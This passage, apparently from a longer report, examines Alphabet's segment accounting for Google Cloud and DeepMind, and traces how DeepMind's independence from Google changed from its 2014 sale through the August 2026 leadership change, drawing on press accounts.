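In 2023, charging Google Cloud with a fifth of the Alphabet-level loss would have eliminated its first annual profit. By the first half of 2026, the segment could have absorbed the whole loss and still earned $4.2 billion. How Alphabet allocates the loss no longer determines whether Google Cloud reports a profit, but it still affects the size of that profit. The allocation also explains little of the recent improvement in Google Cloud's margin. The reported margin rose by 15.1 points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026,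 and would have risen by 13.6 points if Alphabet had allocated the Alphabet-level loss in proportion to revenue in both periods.

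## What happened to DeepMind's independence

Whether DeepMind lost its independence from Google when Alphabet took it out of Other Bets depends on what kind of independence is meant. That could mean owning itself, controlling its budget, choosing its research, or giving people outside its parent company a say over its safety and ethics. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory depended on Google's money from then on, but it still chose most of its own research for years. It is harder to establish how much outside oversight DeepMind ever had, because the main accounts rely on unnamed sources.

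### The terms of the 2014 sale

In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843, Hodson reports that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, and Hassabis refused to be interviewed. By Hodson's account, DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity with access to Google's cash and computing power. Hassabis also insisted that it stay in London.

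Elon Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis seems to have chosen Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. A LessWrong forum review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, reaches this conclusion. The reviewer found conflicting accounts of which bidder had offered DeepMind more autonomy.

The best-known condition of the sale concerned ethics. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London drew up. If DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at intellectual tasks generally, the agreement gave an Ethics Board control of the core AGI technology. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.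 Later accounts say the sale also required a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology.

Even if the source was right about the contract, the board was a limited safeguard. Its power applied to a technology that did not yet exist, so it had no evident say over ordinary products. Neither company published the members' names, but a second unnamed source told Hodson that DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, all sat on it. A board that includes the people who run the laboratory could protect it from its owner, but provides weak outside oversight.

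DeepMind had no comparable protection for its budget. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone and billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million. It lost £282 million that year, which Alphabet had to cover. Porat, the finance chief, had a reputation for cutting back loss-making ventures, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be next.

DeepMind had much more freedom in research. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, described it as largely independent until the AI boom that followed ChatGPT, with room for speculative work on subjects such as robotics and protein folding. Hodson also wrote in 2019 that Google had not interfered much. One reason was that many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would have been worse off if they had left for Facebook or Apple. This gave Hassabis bargaining power but no legal right, and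 that power depended on his staff wanting to stay. But even then, some researchers complained about the layers of internal approval that DeepMind itself required before they could submit a paper.

The transfer of DeepMind's health division showed how quickly Google could take over part of the laboratory. Suleyman led the division, which was developing Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. In November 2018 Google announced its own health business, and the news that DeepMind Health would join it came five days later. Hodson learned through freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contracts had moved to Google yet, and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

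That division had an outside Independent Review Panel, which included prominent figures from British health care and technology. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. People familiar with his departure said he considered the panel closer to window-dressing than real oversight, and that Suleyman had dismissed his request for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind's spokesperson did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, thought it had gone further than Bracken expected, since members were not bound by confidentiality and could criticise the company openly. Their criticism could embarrass DeepMind, but the panel did not prevent the transfer.

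### The attempt to gain a separate legal structure

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to replace these informal protections with a legal structure of their own. The main account is Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the plans. According to The Verge's summary, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

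They proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). A partial spin-out would have given DeepMind other shareholders besides Alphabet. A nonprofit structure would have gone further, since nonprofits usually have no owners who can take out profits. Either option would have changed who legally controlled the laboratory, which neither the Ethics Board nor Hassabis's influence could do.

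Google refused, reportedly because of the money it had already put into DeepMind, and ended the talks in late April 2021. Instead of a separate structure, DeepMind was left with an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives, according to Singh. This was close to the opposite of what the founders had wanted. DeepMind told the press it still had "operational autonomy", a claim about day-to-day management rather than ownership.

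Google's position was understandable because by 2021 it had covered years of losses, and a separate DeepMind might have kept the most valuable results out of its reach. The founders' concern was also reasonable, because Google could withdraw any freedom that rested only on its goodwill. DeepMind had also lost a sympathetic superior by then. Hodson described Larry Page, a Google co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive in early 2019, as an ally of the laboratory and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced Page that December. From then on, the person with final authority over DeepMind was also responsible for the products that could use its research.

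### Control after the merger

The 2023 merger with Brain gave Hassabis a larger organisation to run, but also much more responsibility for Google's products. In his note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) argued that the changes would speed up progress and help the company develop more capable AI "safely and responsibly". Competition was another motive. Bloomberg's *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. The teams that joined in 2024 brought more of the work on Gemini under Hassabis.

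Hassabis's control was not complete. In 2025 Pichai also made Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect, to bring DeepMind's models into Google's products faster. Kavukcuoglu reported directly to Pichai in the new role and to Hassabis in the old one, and he was to move from London to California, according to Reuters. The appointment came more than a year before Hassabis stepped back. An unnamed engineer later said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

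There is some evidence that integration worked. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Cai writes in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (Reuters, August 2026) that the industry widely saw it as closing the gap with the leading models. After the release, OpenAI declared an internal emergency of its own. But joining the two laboratories did not give Google a lasting lead. Google fell behind again in 2026, particularly in coding, and by August its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates.

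The harm to other research is harder to measure. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory had become more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini, and some researchers thought this was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted them. These were a few people, speaking when morale was low and rivals were offering large sums to recruit staff. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that the unit's fundamental and scientific research still led the world. In the same note he called Google DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google", whereas in 2013 he had negotiated for a separate laboratory.

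Some insiders thought Hassabis had resisted commercial work for too long. People who had worked with him told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money and had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. He shared the chemistry prize in 2024. His allies inside Google denied that he neglected the business. If his critics were right, DeepMind's leaders kept considerable freedom over research after the merger, and Google had a commercial reason to reduce that freedom.

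Staff had less influence over how Google used the results. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed an agreement allowing the US Department of Defense to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after objecting internally for months.

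In May a group of employees in London began trying to unionise. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar agreements with the Pentagon, so an independent DeepMind might have done the same. But if the sale did include a ban on military uses, the ban no longer constrained Google by 2026. None of these accounts describes the Ethics Board intervening.

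### The leadership change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google published two messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He wrote that he felt AGI was close and wanted time for the "big picture". Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Dean left the same day to start a company with three other senior researchers, although a Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected.

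Employees noticed that Kavukcuoglu did not become chief executive. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, some saw the lower title as further reducing the unit's influence within Google. Three unnamed engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters and Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a small step in a gradual trend. Google disputed this, saying that much of the leadership, including Hassabis, would stay in London and that the unit would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

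The new title may have changed less than it seemed to. The Information's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* argued that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day, and Pichai had long been both men's boss. The clearer loss for DeepMind was that Hassabis, a founder with a strong personal following, no longer managed it. He was to advise the unit's leaders but have few direct reports, according to Cai. A source told Cai that senior Google Cloud leaders welcomed the appointment and that Gemini would probably become more product-oriented. Much of DeepMind's freedom had depended on Hassabis being able to say no to such leaders.

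### Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery business that Alphabet launched as a separate company in November 2021 (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*). The launch came about six months after Google ended the talks on DeepMind's own structure. Alphabet was evidently willing to set up a separate company for one application of DeepMind's research, though it would not give up control of the laboratory itself.

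Isomorphic, which remains in Other Bets, has shareholders outside Alphabet. In March 2025 it raised $600 million in its first external funding round, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Alphabet and its investment fund GV also took part.

Outside investors usually gain legal rights, such as access to information or a vote on major transactions. Alphabet would probably have to negotiate with Isomorphic's outside investors before merging the company into Google. DeepMind had no outside shareholders after 2014. Such protection comes from selling shares, regardless of the segment in which Alphabet reports the company.

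### Whether the accounting led or followed

The table compares changes in control with DeepMind's place in Alphabet's accounts.

| Date | Change in control | Place in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Part of Google's results |
| November 2018 | Google begins taking over DeepMind Health | Other Bets, since 2015 |
| December 2019 | Pichai becomes chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google | Other Bets |
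| April 2021 | Google ends the talks on a separate structure | Other Bets |
| January 2023 | None announced | Moves to corporate costs |
| April 2023 | DeepMind and Brain merge under Hassabis | Corporate costs; Brain's costs follow from the second quarter |
| 2025 | Kavukcuoglu gains a direct line to Pichai | Alphabet-level activities |
| August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu replaces Hassabis as day-to-day head | Alphabet-level activities |

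DeepMind lost its health division and failed to win a separate structure while it was still in Other Bets. The talks about that structure ended 21 months before Alphabet announced the reporting change. Being in Other Bets gave DeepMind no shares, board seats or veto over Google's decisions. Alphabet owned all of DeepMind Technologies Limited before and after the move.

An accounting change preceded a change in control of DeepMind only once, when Alphabet announced the new reporting in February 2023, eleven weeks before the merger with Brain. Pichai may already have been considering the merger by then, since ChatGPT's launch had alarmed Google the previous November. But Alphabet mentioned no such plan and attributed the new reporting to collaboration that had grown over several years. The accounting change is unlikely to have caused the merger, since companies normally decide how to run a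 business before they change how they report its segments.

Another reason to doubt that the move marked Google's absorption of DeepMind is that Alphabet kept the laboratory's costs out of Google's segments. After the merger, it took Brain's costs out of those segments too. The heads of search and cloud did not have to cover DeepMind's costs from their own results, which may even have given the laboratory some protection from their demands.

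The reporting change is still modest evidence that what Alphabet wanted from DeepMind had shifted. Porat's explanation suggests that by early 2023 Alphabet was treating the laboratory as a source of technology for its other businesses. The merger and the growing emphasis on Gemini strengthened that role.
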